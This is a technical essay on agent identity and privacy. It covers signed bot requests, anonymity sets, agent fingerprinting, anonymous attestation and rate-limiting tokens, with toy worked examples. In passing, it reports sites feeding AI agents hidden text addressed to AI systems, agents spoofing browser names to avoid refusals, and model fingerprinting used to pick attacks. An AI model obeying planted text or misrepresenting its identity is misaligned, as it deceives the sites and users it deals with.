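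A hash hides its input only from people who cannot guess it. Suppose a report contains the hash of "Find a flight to Denver on 14 March for a job interview". An employer that obtains the report and suspects an interview could hash thousands of similar sentences until one matches. The agent can prevent this by adding a long random number to the request before hashing it, and giving that number only to those entitled to check the request.

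If an agent uses the same signing key everywhere, services can recognize it by that key, even if no certificate connects the key to a person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's national identity system for agents, in which each agent has one public identifier for all services. Services that pool their records can build a profile of the agent, but they cannot learn from the identity system whose agent it is. This gives little privacy to a person whose agent works only for them, because an airline that has sold them a ticket can add their name to the profile. The loss of privacy should be limited to that agent, since services cannot use its profile to find the owner's other agents, except sub-agents that share its keys.

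Delegation credentials can disclose far more. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent, because agents now often impersonate their users and leave no record of who acted. Such a token is useful in a dispute, but it also identifies the traveller to every comparison site that only needed to show a fare. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal to extend a common sign-in standard to agents, warns that chains of delegation may expose an organisation's structure and workflows. If a company's acquisitions team delegates a booking to a travel agent, the airline could learn from the chain which team is travelling. A field for the purpose of the trip is worse, because it could record that the traveller is going to a job interview.

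If a service asks the issuer each time whether a credential is still valid, the issuer gets a record of where the traveller does business. The verifier collects a similar record when each service forwards reports to it. The passport model avoids this, because the agent gets its verdict first and the verifier need not know where it will go. Single-use tokens raise a related problem, according to *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), because an agent may have to return to the party that vouches for it before visiting each new site. However, less contact with the issuer means slower cancellation. If services accept a credential for an hour without asking, the agent may still be able to book for up to an hour after the traveller withdraws permission.

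### What the agent's owner gives away

The agent's owner also has secrets, such as the agent's instructions and which model it uses. A hash does not disclose either, but competitors can use a model hash to see when the owner changes models and whether two products share one. The proposed token format for agents includes the addresses an agent may call, which could reveal the owner's suppliers. A busy website could also count chip identifiers to estimate how many servers the owner runs.

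A website may be able to identify an agent's model even when the model's name is withheld. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. They trained a classifier to name the model from the clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing that a website can observe. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with how many of that model's runs it identifies. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, where random guessing would give about 7%.

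The classifier relied heavily on the harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks. When trained on one harness, it did little better than chance on another, but it scored 74–81% when trained on both. Random delays between actions made it less reliable until Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on delayed recordings. A website with examples of an agent's combination of model and harness can therefore often identify the model and choose attacks known to work on it. The researchers did not try to recover an agent's instructions, which are probably harder to infer.

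### How Web Bot Auth names an agent

Many agents announce themselves in the User-Agent header, a line in each web request that names the client's software. Anyone can write "ChatGPT-User" there. Some companies also publish the network addresses their agents use, but dedicated addresses are expensive, and those rented from a cloud provider are hard to tie to one company. **Web Bot Auth** uses a signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an IETF draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describe the procedure:

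1. The AI company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs the airline's host name, the signature's start and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. It should also sign a nonce and the address of the directory.
3. The airline fetches the directory or uses a recent copy, finds the key and verifies the signature.

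The directory's address identifies the agent, so the company can replace its keys without losing its reputation. A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The airline usually learns only which platform the agent belongs to, because all the platform's customers can use the same key.

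The minimum signature also protects very little of the request. If it covers only the host name, anyone who sees one request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent that submits a booking should also sign the page's address, the type of request and a hash of the form's contents. The airline can reject repeated nonces to prevent anyone from sending the same booking twice.

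Meunier and Major forbid tying a key to a specific person, but the protocol doesn't enforce this rule. The draft lets an agent point to keys at almost any web address, so an AI company could give customer 8841 a separate address and key. The airline could then block that customer without blocking the whole platform. But the hotel, a clinic and a job site would see the same identifier, and any of them that knew the customer's name could reveal it to the others. The customer couldn't delete the identifier the way web users delete cookies, and would have to ask the AI company for a new one. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls extending Web Bot Auth to individual users "an unacceptable privacy risk".

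Meunier and Major's proposal lets an agent sign extra headers, such as one that states its intent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes standard headers for the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent. In its example, the user is "anonymous", and a delegation token lets the agent use the person's subscriptions without revealing who they are. This protects the user only if the token differs from site to site and sites accept anonymous users. Once a standard field for the user exists, site operators will be tempted to require a name in it.

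### Calculating the anonymity set

An **anonymity set** is the group of possible holders among whom an observer cannot tell the actual one apart. If *k* of *N* users share an attribute, seeing it gives the observer log₂(*N*/*k*) bits of information. Each bit halves the group. Suppose the AI company has 1,000,000 users and 200 of them share the traveller's configuration. Seeing that configuration gives the airline

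log₂(1,000,000 / 200) = log₂(5,000) ≈ 12.3 bits.

Singling out one user in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, so the airline needs another 7.6. A home airport used by one user in 200 would provide them, if airport and configuration are unrelated. Even then, the airline cannot be sure it has found the traveller. Each of the other 199 people with the same configuration has a 1-in-200 chance of using that airport, so the chance that none of them do is (199/200)¹⁹⁹, or about 37%. If only one user in 2,000 used the airport, the traveller would be the only match about 91% of the time.

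Bits from related attributes may not simply be added. Suppose 1,000 of the million users ask for medical assistance, which on its own gives 10 bits. Adding the 12.3 bits from the configuration gives 22.3, apparently more than enough to identify one person. But if the configuration exists for passengers with medical needs, perhaps 150 of its 200 users make the same request. The group then shrinks only from 200 to 150, and the request adds log₂(200/150), or about 0.4 bits. The correct sum uses the second attribute's frequency among people who already have the first:

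total bits = log₂(1 / P(A)) + log₂(1 / P(B given A)).

Attributes can also reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. If half of all users write to their agents in English, knowing that a user does so gives one bit of information, but if only one of the 200 users who match the other attributes writes in English, it identifies that person.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven browsing agents. Four of them reported the same screen size and number of processor cores on the same Mac, so counting the two details separately would exaggerate what they reveal. Other details reveal more in combination. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac's Cmd+V. Each detail is common, but few visitors have both.

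A builder should count only the users who could plausibly have made the request. If one in 50 of the 200 is active in a given hour, the traveller is one of only four possible people. Rescorla and Barnes add that a site that vouches for its own visitors could secretly use a different key for each, leaving every visitor in a group of one. Even a large group does not protect a fact that all its members share. If all 200 use the configuration because of the same medical condition, the airline learns that the traveller has it without knowing their name.

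### Recognising agents that give no name

An agent without a name or credential still reveals information through its browser and behavior. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum. A classifier that used only browser details, such as fonts and screen size, reached an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, while one that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements reached 0.999. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, and several agents pasted whole phrases into forms.

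An airline would probably do worse on its own website. When Wang and colleagues left the flight booking out of the training data, the behavioural score on that task fell to 0.63, although behaviour and browser details together still gave 0.97. The visitors in their study were also all either students or one of seven known agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) also distinguished six agents from people and from each other, using network connections, request headers and browser details. Tools meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to detect.

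These methods can identify the agent product but not the person using it. Cloudflare notes that agents on one platform run the same software and hardware, which makes individual users hard to tell apart. An agent in the traveller's own browser lacks this protection. The students' computers produced 57 different browser fingerprints, and most of the local agents that Wang and colleagues tested passed on the details of the computer they ran on. A hosted agent therefore gives the traveller more privacy from the airline but less from the AI company.

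### The case for and against identifying agents

Liability is a strong reason to identify agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law has to establish which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable. Agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, so investigators may be unable to identify the one responsible afterwards unless someone kept a record. Rescorla and Barnes favour anonymous credentials, but they accept that anonymity rules out auditing a particular agent's behaviour and generally prevents a site from keeping a list of blocked agents. Anonymity also makes some abuse harder to notice, such as an agent trying stolen passwords.

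Honest users can suffer too, because a site that cannot single out an abuser may block everyone on the same platform. Naming the platforms does not solve this, and it works poorly against a malicious platform, which can abandon its directory and set up another. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

Tracking is the main objection to identifying individual users, but identifying only the platform can still lead to discrimination. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, using the same software under different names. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused it, compared with 5.7% when it used an unknown bot's name and 0.5% when it claimed to be Firefox. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the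 software claimed to be Chrome, so agents have a good reason to lie about their identity. Some sites, including travel sites, refused automated clients whatever name they gave. Such refusals also shut out people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, as in one of Flanagan's examples.

Signatures could prevent some of these refusals. Anthropic's page-fetching service, which sends requests from addresses the company publishes, received 77% of 180 pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it. Many sites therefore seem to object to an unproven name more than to the agent itself. As Chen and colleagues conclude, signed requests would let any operator prove its identity without owning network addresses. But sites might still refuse operators less well known than Anthropic, because a hobbyist's valid signature would prove only that the request came from an address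 they don't recognize.

Someone still has to decide which names to admit, and a few companies already make or enforce many of those decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai filter traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the refusals of agents fetching a page for a user, 88% came from sites whose published rules for bots did not exclude those agents. If the two companies admitted only agents with recognised signatures, they would in effect decide who may run an agent on much of the web. Rescorla and Barnes want sites to see only that an agent belongs to an approved group, so that sites cannot easily discriminate against one member, but whoever approves the group would still be a gatekeeper.

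Sites that admit an agent can also show it different content from what they show browsers, though Chen and colleagues found little of this. Four sites gave AI agents, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems. One was a major news publisher whose page for agents carried a bank's sponsored copy. The study compared text and could miss some price changes, so it does not show whether airlines quote agents different fares.

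For most purposes, naming the platform is enough, provided the platform can trace a complaint to a customer and will act on it. The airline can send the AI company the reference for an abusive session and cut the whole platform's quota if the abuse continues. This gives the AI company a reason to suspend a paying customer, but some honest customers will lose access whenever it delays. The airline would then want a way to limit each customer without learning who the customer is.

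## Attesting software without identifying the machine or its owner

Withholding the traveller's name does little to protect their privacy if the agent's attestation report contains a chip identifier that the airline and the hotel can match. A private form of attestation would show the airline that approved software is running on genuine hardware and reveal nothing else about the machine. The airline could not tell which chip signed a report, or whether two reports came from the same chip. It also would not see the software's private instructions or model weights.

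Several methods come close to attesting software without identifying the machine or its owner. They differ mainly in who could still link the machine's visits to each other, and so in whom the traveller has to trust.

### Passing on only the verdict

In the simplest method, the verifier reads the whole report and gives the airline only a signed verdict, such as "approved travel agent on genuine hardware". This works with every current chip because it doesn't change the hardware's report.

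Even without a chip identifier, the verdict can let services link an agent's visits. If it gives the time of the check to the millisecond, the airline and the hotel can use that time to recognise the same check. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) describes an attestation service for Intel's older SGX technology that gives only the date for this reason. A public key included to prevent relay attacks also links visits, unless the agent uses a new key and a separate verdict for each service.

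The verifier still receives the chip identifier in every report. If it shares its records with the airline, or if someone steals them, the agent's visits become linkable again.

### Certifying a new key for a known machine

A chip maker could put the same secret key in every chip to keep verifiers from identifying individual machines. But *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) points out that once someone extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fake ones.

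The industry's first solution, designed for TPMs, was a **privacy certification authority**, an intermediary that knows the permanent key of every valid TPM:

1. The machine generates a new key pair for its dealings with the airline.
2. It sends the new public key to the authority and uses its permanent key to prove that the request comes from a real TPM.
3. The authority checks that the permanent key is on its list and issues a certificate for the new key. The certificate doesn't mention the permanent one.
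4. The machine signs its report with the new key and sends the report and the certificate to the airline.

If the machine uses a different key for the hotel, the two companies see no shared identifier. The authority can remove a permanent key from its list after a theft, and can refuse a machine that requests suspiciously many certificates. But the authority's records connect every new key to a machine, so an airline that obtains them can identify the agent's machine. Camenisch adds that the authority must be online for every transaction, yet as secure as certificate authorities that normally work offline.

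### Signing as an anonymous member of a group

**Direct Anonymous Attestation** (DAA) removes the intermediary from individual transactions. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) bases the scheme on group signatures, which anyone can check with the group's single public key without learning which member signed. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, adopted the scheme.

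To join a group, a machine chooses a secret number *f*, proves to an issuer that it is genuine, and receives a credential for *f* without revealing *f*. To sign a report, the machine randomises the credential so that it looks different each time, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential and knows the matching secret. The issuer cannot recognise the randomised credential. An issuer and a verifier who compare records therefore gain no advantage in identifying the machine, according to *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026).

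The machine also sends a number

*N* = *ζᶠ*,

where *ζ* (zeta) is a base that both sides know, and proves that *f* is the secret in its credential. If the machine picks a random *ζ* each time, *N* changes each time and nobody can link its visits. If *ζ* comes from a hash of the airline's name, the machine sends the airline the same *N* on every visit, which gives it a pseudonym there.

Suppose *f* is 7 and all results are remainders after division by 23. The airline's base is 2, so it always receives 13, the remainder of 2⁷ (128). The hotel's base is 3, so it always receives 2, the remainder of 3⁷ (2,187). Anyone can find *f* by trial and error when the numbers are this small, but if they are hundreds of digits long, it should be infeasible to find *f* or to work out that both pseudonyms were made with it.

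The anonymity depends on three conditions. The group has to be large, although Birkholz and colleagues set no minimum size. The issuer has to use one key for the whole group, because an issuer that secretly gave each machine its own "group" key could recognise every machine. Finally, the software around the TPM must not add identifiers to the TPM's messages. Camenisch notes that it can, because it handles all of them. In the flight example, the AI company controls that software, so the traveller relies on the company not to add identifiers.

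**Enhanced Privacy ID** (EPID) was Intel's version of DAA for SGX. Intel grouped processors of the same type with the same firmware version, and according to its documentation, each group contained millions of machines. A signature therefore revealed the processor type and firmware version but not the individual chip. A machine whose owner was slow to install updates might have been in a smaller group.

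EPID hid the machine's identity, but Intel's service still received information about each check because Intel encrypted the reports so that only its own service could verify them. Chen and colleagues list what each check revealed to the service: which company was asking, possibly its network address, which program it was checking, who had signed that program, and the 64 bytes of data the program had put in the report.

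| Method | What the airline receives | Who can link two visits by one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | The chip identifier | Anyone who sees both reports |
| Verdict only | The verifier's statement | The verifier, and anyone with its records |
| Privacy certification authority | A key made for the airline | The authority, and anyone with its records |
| DAA, random base | A group signature | Nobody, from the signatures alone |
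| DAA, base tied to the airline | A group signature and a pseudonym | The airline, for visits to its own site |
| EPID through Intel's service | Intel's verdict on a group signature | Nobody, from signatures with random bases, though Intel saw each check |

All the entries assume that nothing else identifies the machine, but its network address often will unless the agent connects through a proxy that many machines share.

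### Why Intel returned to identifiable processors

Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) states that Intel chose EPID to protect users' privacy, but that large enterprises and service providers wanted to run their own attestation services. Intel offered them a new system, DCAP, in which each processor has its own certificate. Intel's guide to DCAP gives four reasons for the system: some networks cannot reach internet services while running, some organisations don't want to outsource decisions about trust, some distributed applications should not depend on a single verifier, and some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy protections.

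EPID's privacy is a problem for data centres checking their own servers, and this is the only complaint that is a reason to give up anonymity. The others are about Intel's central service, and OPERA largely answered them while keeping group signatures. It runs the issuer and the signer inside SGX, where anyone can check their published code, and lets the service requesting the attestation verify the signature itself. Its machines still have to contact Intel periodically, for example once a day, so it would not suit a network with no internet access.

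Speed was probably not the obstacle either. Chen and colleagues found that producing and verifying an OPERA report on a laptop took about 19 ms, compared with about 204 ms through Intel's service, most of it spent contacting Intel. On different hardware, Sakurai measured about 14 ms for an ordinary check of an Intel TDX report.

Chen and colleagues warned that the new certificates would identify the machine to anyone who received them. In a public cloud, an attacker could use a certificate to find out which server a program runs on, rent space on the same server and attack the program from there. Intel adopted the certificates anyway. SGX now supports only attestation that uses them, and Intel has discontinued the EPID service.

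An agent on the traveller's own computer is affected most. Intel had described the EPID service as meant for PCs and workstations, and it has also discontinued SGX on consumer machines, partly because of SGX's performance. The remaining option for these machines is a TPM with DAA, which has an open-source library that its developers consider ready for production. But the draft by Birkholz and colleagues that would fit DAA into the IETF's attestation architecture expired in September 2026, during the working group's final review. A hosted agent on an AMD server can still use the provider-specific key, whose certificate does not identify the chip.

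### Hiding which version is running

An anonymous signature does not hide the machine's identity if the measurement it signs is unique to that machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require evidence that does not single out the machine, and suggest **property-based attestation** where the evidence would otherwise be unique. The machine then proves that its software has some property, such as being on a list of approved versions, instead of giving the exact measurement.

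Suppose the AI company runs twelve variants of its travel agent, and only 200 of its million users have the variant for passengers who need medical help. An exact measurement shows that the traveller is one of those 200. If the airline's list contains all twelve variants, the airline learns only that the agent is running one of them, and the traveller could be any of the million. A verifier can read the measurement and tell the airline this, or the machine can prove it cryptographically. Birkholz and colleagues cite a published scheme that needs no trusted third party.

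This gives the airline less precise control. If one variant turns out to leak medical notes, the airline can't pick out the agents that run it. Whoever maintains the list has to remove the variant, and the airline has to insist on proofs against the new list. Until then, the airline can't trust any agent more than it trusts the worst variant on the list. Some properties are also much harder to establish than others. A computer can check whether a hash is on a list, but somebody has to read the code to decide whether it keeps medical notes private.

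### Keeping the model and instructions secret

Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail measures a public wrapper but not the private agent inside it, so the airline learns nothing about the agent itself. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes measuring the private part too and letting only an auditor see what the hashes stand for.

In Bicakci's example, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants should not see the scoring rules, because they could then tailor their applications to the model, but an appeals board should be able to check that the agency used its declared rules. A TEE therefore produces a signed record for each application. The record contains hashes of the original submission and of a cleaned-up copy, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the model's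 output. The board can compare the hashes with the approved ones.

The AI company could likewise show its travel agent's instructions to an auditor, who would sign a statement that instructions with this hash meet the airline's requirements. The airline would see the hash and the statement, but not the instructions.

In Bicakci's design, the program that strips hidden instructions out of applications runs outside the TEE, so hardware attestation doesn't cover it. An auditor who doubts the result has to repeat that step.

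### Proving facts about a report without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof could hide the machine without a group issuer or any change to the chips. The agent's machine would obtain an ordinary report, keep it private, and prove the following to the airline:

- a chain of valid signatures connects the report to Intel's or AMD's root key;
- its measurement is on the airline's list, debug mode is off and the firmware is recent enough;
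- it contains the nonce that the airline has just sent and the key that protects the connection.

The airline would see the list, the nonce and the key, but not the report or the chip's certificate. The AI company could safely generate the proof itself, because it could not feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement.

Lu and Sun's *Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presents a working prototype of a related idea from TikTok. A cloud company's verifier checks a report and proves that it did so correctly, so users don't have to trust it. The verifier still sees the whole report, because the design is meant to catch a faulty verifier, not to hide the machine. A group of organisations would audit the procedure and generate one key for making proofs and another for checking them. Because the reference values are built into the procedure, each new release of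 the agent would apparently need new keys. Lu and Sun give no timings.

Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, applies zero-knowledge proofs to AI agents specifically. The agent makes a proof on its own machine and sends only the proof, which the verifier checks without seeing the data behind it. The draft specifies less than this outline suggests:

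| Part of the protocol | State in the draft |
|---|---|
| Messages, roles and error codes | Specified |
| Freshness | A new nonce every time; a recommended limit of 300 seconds on age |
| Proof system | Left open |
| Statement to be proved | Left to the implementer, with one example: the configuration's hash matches an enrolled value |
| Speed | "Illustrative" prototype figures: about 187 ms to make a proof, under 5 ms to check it |
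| Prompt injection, or new weights after enrolment | Not detected |

Damodaran also describes the proof as showing that an authorised model carried out a task correctly. That is a far larger claim than matching a hash, and Bicakci considers such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. The 187 ms figure is plausible only for something like a hash match. Damodaran does not name the hardware or explain the test condition "n=10,000". Damodaran's version of 31 March 2026 required a particular proof system, with proofs in under 200 ms. The version of 5 April dropped that requirement and kept the speed as an illustration.

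The message format also weakens anonymity. Every response must include an identifier for the agent's machine or software, along with its jurisdiction and where it keeps data. If the identifier is permanent, the airline and the hotel can match it, however good the proof is. An implementer could use a new identifier for each service, but the draft doesn't require this. For routine requests, the agent also sends the evidence itself instead of a proof. The draft expired on 7 October 2026. A builder could reuse its message formats but would have to design the private part of the check separately.

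### Proving that an endorsed machine signed

Ownership endorsements work by matching a chip identifier, and anonymous attestation removes the number that the airline needs for the comparison.

One solution is for a verifier to check the report, confirm that the chip's number is among the endorsed ones, and tell the airline only that the machine passed. Chen and colleagues outline a version in which the traveller doesn't have to trust the verifier's staff. The issuer, running as published code inside a TEE, examines a processor's certificate without recording it or passing it on, then gives the machine a key for anonymous group signatures. The airline learns the identity of the issuer's server, which is the same for every agent. A builder would have to add the endorsement check to this design. The issuer's server would also need the best physical protection, because anyone who extracted its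 key could enrol any number of fake machines.

Alternatively, the machine can prove that its chip belongs to an endorsed set. The cloud company hashes each chip identifier, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To show that one chip is in a set of 1,048,576, a machine needs only 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. It keeps its identifier and these hashes private, and proves in zero knowledge that combining them produces the published hash. It must also prove that the same identifier appears in the chip maker's certificate for the key that signed the report. Otherwise an attacker could combine a forged report with somebody else's identifier.

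This second proof can also hide the owner. If several cloud companies combine their chips in one set, the airline cannot tell which of them runs the machine. The airline then has to accept the physical security of the least careful company in the set.

For a flight booking, a verifier that withholds the identifier is more practical because it needs no new cryptography. The proof of membership is worth the extra work if the airline and the verifier might share records, or if a government could demand them.

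### Revoking a stolen key when signers are anonymous

Suppose a thief extracts an anonymous signing key from one machine and uses it to sign reports for software outside any TEE. With ordinary certificates, the chip maker can add the stolen key's certificate to a revocation list. A group signature doesn't show which key made it, so the airline needs another way to reject the thief's reports. Its options depend on what has been discovered about the theft.

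If somebody has published the key, the airline can raise the base to the power of each known stolen secret and reject the signature if any result matches the *N* it received. In the example above, it would compute 2⁷, get 13 and reject the signature. This works for random bases too, because the machine sends its base along with *N*. But the test also exposes the machine's rightful user, because anyone who has kept old signatures can run it on them and find every earlier visit made with that key.

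**The thief keeps the stolen key secret but uses it heavily.** If the base is tied to the airline, all signatures made with the key carry the same pseudonym, and the airline can refuse a pseudonym that appears too often. Camenisch lets each verifier decide the threshold and how often the base should change. The threshold is hard to set when agents share servers, because an honest machine that serves thousands of travellers may look like a heavily used stolen key.

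When someone found a signature from an abusive machine, EPID let the issuer add it to a list. According to Birkholz and colleagues, each machine then has to prove, as part of its attestation, that its credential did not produce any signature on the list. This works even if nobody knows the stolen key, but each listed signature adds one more fact to prove at every check. Chen and colleagues tested OPERA with empty lists, so its 19 ms does not include this extra work.

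If the issuer suspects a theft but cannot tell which key was stolen, it can close the group, create a new one and make every machine enrol again. Legitimate machines lose access until they re-enrol, and the thief has to pass the enrolment check. Regularly renewing credentials has a similar effect with less disruption. In OPERA, machines periodically have Intel confirm that they are still valid, so a machine that Intel has revoked soon stops receiving up-to-date credentials.

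None of these methods catches a thief who keeps the key secret and uses it rarely. For the medical notes, the airline should refuse random bases and require a pseudonym tied to the airline's name, so that it can limit how often anyone uses a stolen key there. But the pseudonym belongs to a machine, and a hosted agent's machine may serve thousands of people, so the airline cannot use it to limit one customer.

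## Admitting and limiting agents with anonymous credentials

Suppose the airline wants to limit each of the AI company's customers to 100 requests an hour. It can't count by network address, because thousands of customers share the company's servers. An identifier for each customer would let the airline count accurately, but also track them. With an anonymous credential, the agent can prove that its user is a customer with requests left this hour, and the airline can't tell which customer it is or whether the same person came yesterday.

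### Signing a token without seeing it

The simplest method is to give the agent a supply of single-use tokens. Each token carries a **blind signature**, which the signer makes without seeing what it signs. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. The signature on a message *m* is the remainder of *mᵈ* after division by *n*. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power *e* and taking the remainder after division by *n*, which should be *m*.

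Suppose *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, and the agent wants a signature on the message 9.

1. The agent picks a random blinding factor, 2. It calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, takes the remainder, 17, and sends that to the signer.
2. The signer calculates 17²⁷, which leaves a remainder of 8, and returns 8.
3. The agent divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4.
4. Anyone can now check that 4 is a valid signature on 9, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9.

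This works because raising a number to the power 27 undoes cubing here. The signer therefore returns twice the signature on 9, and only the agent knows to divide by 2.

The signer can't work out the message from 17. An agent with the message 8 and the blinding factor 4 would also have sent 17, because 8 × 4³ = 512 leaves the same remainder. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that this concealment is perfect and doesn't depend on the signer's computing power. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out the private key and forge tokens, but still couldn't link a token to the request that produced it.

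### Privacy Pass and its limits for agents

**Privacy Pass**, a set of IETF standards, uses blind signatures to admit web visitors anonymously. It separates the vouching party, which confirms that a visitor qualifies, from the issuer, which signs the tokens. Cloudflare suggests that AI platforms act as vouching parties for their own users. For the flight, the procedure would be:

1. The traveller logs in to the AI company, which checks that this customer has not yet drawn 100 tokens this hour.
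2. The agent generates a random 32-byte string *k*, blinds it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the blinded string. The agent removes the blinding and obtains σ, a signature on *k*. The token is the pair (*k*, σ).
4. The agent sends the token with its request. The airline checks σ with the issuer's public key, checks that nobody has used *k* before, and lets the request through.

The airline has to trust the AI company to count honestly, since the company could approve 1,000 tokens for a favoured customer. Cloudflare expects reputation to prevent this, because an issuer can stop accepting a platform that approves too many. The Privacy Pass standard is meant to keep even the vouching party from recognising a token later, but the AI company also runs the agent and can see where it uses each one, so the tokens protect the traveller's privacy only from the airline, the hotel and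 the issuer.

Traffic is one of the three problems Cloudflare lists with using these tokens to limit agents. With 2,048-bit RSA keys, the agent sends 256 bytes and receives another 256 for every token. If a million customers each drew 100 tokens an hour, that would come to about 51 GB an hour. At the 2.69 ms per signature that Cloudflare measured, the issuer would also need about 75 processor cores working continuously. A Privacy Pass variant based on a VOPRF, a keyed function that the issuer evaluates without seeing the input, uses 128 bytes per token and about a tenth as much of the issuer's computing time. However, traffic and computation still grow with every token, and a site needs the issuer's private key to check the tokens.

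Tokens also can't enforce a separate limit at each site. If an agent showed the same token to the airline and the hotel, they could match the two visits, so it needs different tokens for each. An agent that visits 20 sites would need 2,000 tokens an hour, and could then use them all at the airline. The issuer could prevent this only by finding out which site each token was for.

Finally, nobody can cancel a token after the issuer has signed it. If the agent starts trying stolen passwords, the airline can refuse that request, but the agent can keep using its remaining tokens until the issuer changes its key. An expiry date would shorten this period but still wouldn't let the airline single out the abusive user. In July 2026, the IETF working group was taking final comments on an extension that would add one (Schwartz, 2026, *WG Last Call*).

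### One credential for many requests

An **Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential** (ARC) lets an agent make up to *N* requests at each site with only one signature from the issuer. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) defines these credentials using points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result should be infeasible.

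The agent picks a secret number *m₁*. A second number, *m₂*, is a hash of public information such as the issuer's name and the current period. The agent sends both in encrypted form, and the issuer's reply lets it calculate a credential that consists of *m₁* and two points, *U* and *U′*, for which

*U′* = (*x₀* + *x₁m₁* + *x₂m₂*) · *U*,

where *x₀*, *x₁* and *x₂* are the issuer's private key. Only the issuer can produce a matching pair for a new secret. Before each request, the agent multiplies both points by the same random number. The equation still holds, but the airline can't recognise the points.

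The limit comes from a tag that the agent sends with each request:

tag = (*m₁* + *i*)⁻¹ · *T*.

Here *T* is a point calculated from the site's name and other public details, and *i* is a counter that runs from 0 to *N* − 1. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the tag from the secret in a valid credential and that *i* is below the limit. The airline learns neither *m₁* nor *i*, but it stores each tag and refuses any it has already received.

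Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Suppose *m₁* is 3, the limit is three requests, and *T* is 5 for the airline and 7 for the hotel. When *i* is 0, the agent needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3. That number is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12. The airline's tag is then 9, the remainder of 4 × 5 = 20.

| Counter *i* | (3 + *i*)⁻¹ | Airline's tag | Hotel's tag |
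|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

A fourth request to the airline would have to reuse a counter, so its tag would be 9, 4 or 1 again. The airline would refuse it and could link it to the earlier request with that tag. The agent can make its three requests at the same time, and using up its allowance at the airline doesn't affect its allowance at the hotel.

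The toy numbers also show how ARC's privacy could fail. Anyone can divide the airline's tags by 5 and invert the results to get 3, 4 and 5. Dividing the hotel's tags by 7 and inverting the results gives the same numbers, so the two companies can tell they served the same agent. No ordinary computer can do this division on an elliptic curve, but Patton explains that a quantum computer could. A site could store tags now and link them once such a computer exists, which Patton thinks could be as early as 2029.

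This problem ended ARC's progress towards a standard. The working group stopped work on *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) on 22 July 2026 because it had not found "an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability", according to the IETF's record for the document. Patton had presented one candidate in May, based on work by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. In this design, the agent commits to a random polynomial when it obtains the credential, and calculates each tag from the polynomial's value at a different point. Up to *N* tags reveal nothing that connects them. However, the limit then applies to all sites together, and computation grows in proportion to *N* rather than log *N*. The design also lacked a complete security analysis.

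The drafts also had a smaller problem. Yun and colleagues hide the counter, but the message format Faz Hernandez and colleagues published the same month still sends it openly with each token. An airline that received a counter of 87 would know that the agent had made 87 earlier requests in that period, which few users would have done.

### A balance that the site reissues after each request

**Anonymous Credit Tokens** (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The agent starts with a balance, spends part of it on each request, and receives a new credential for the rest. Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, give the following procedure, in which the airline is also the issuer:

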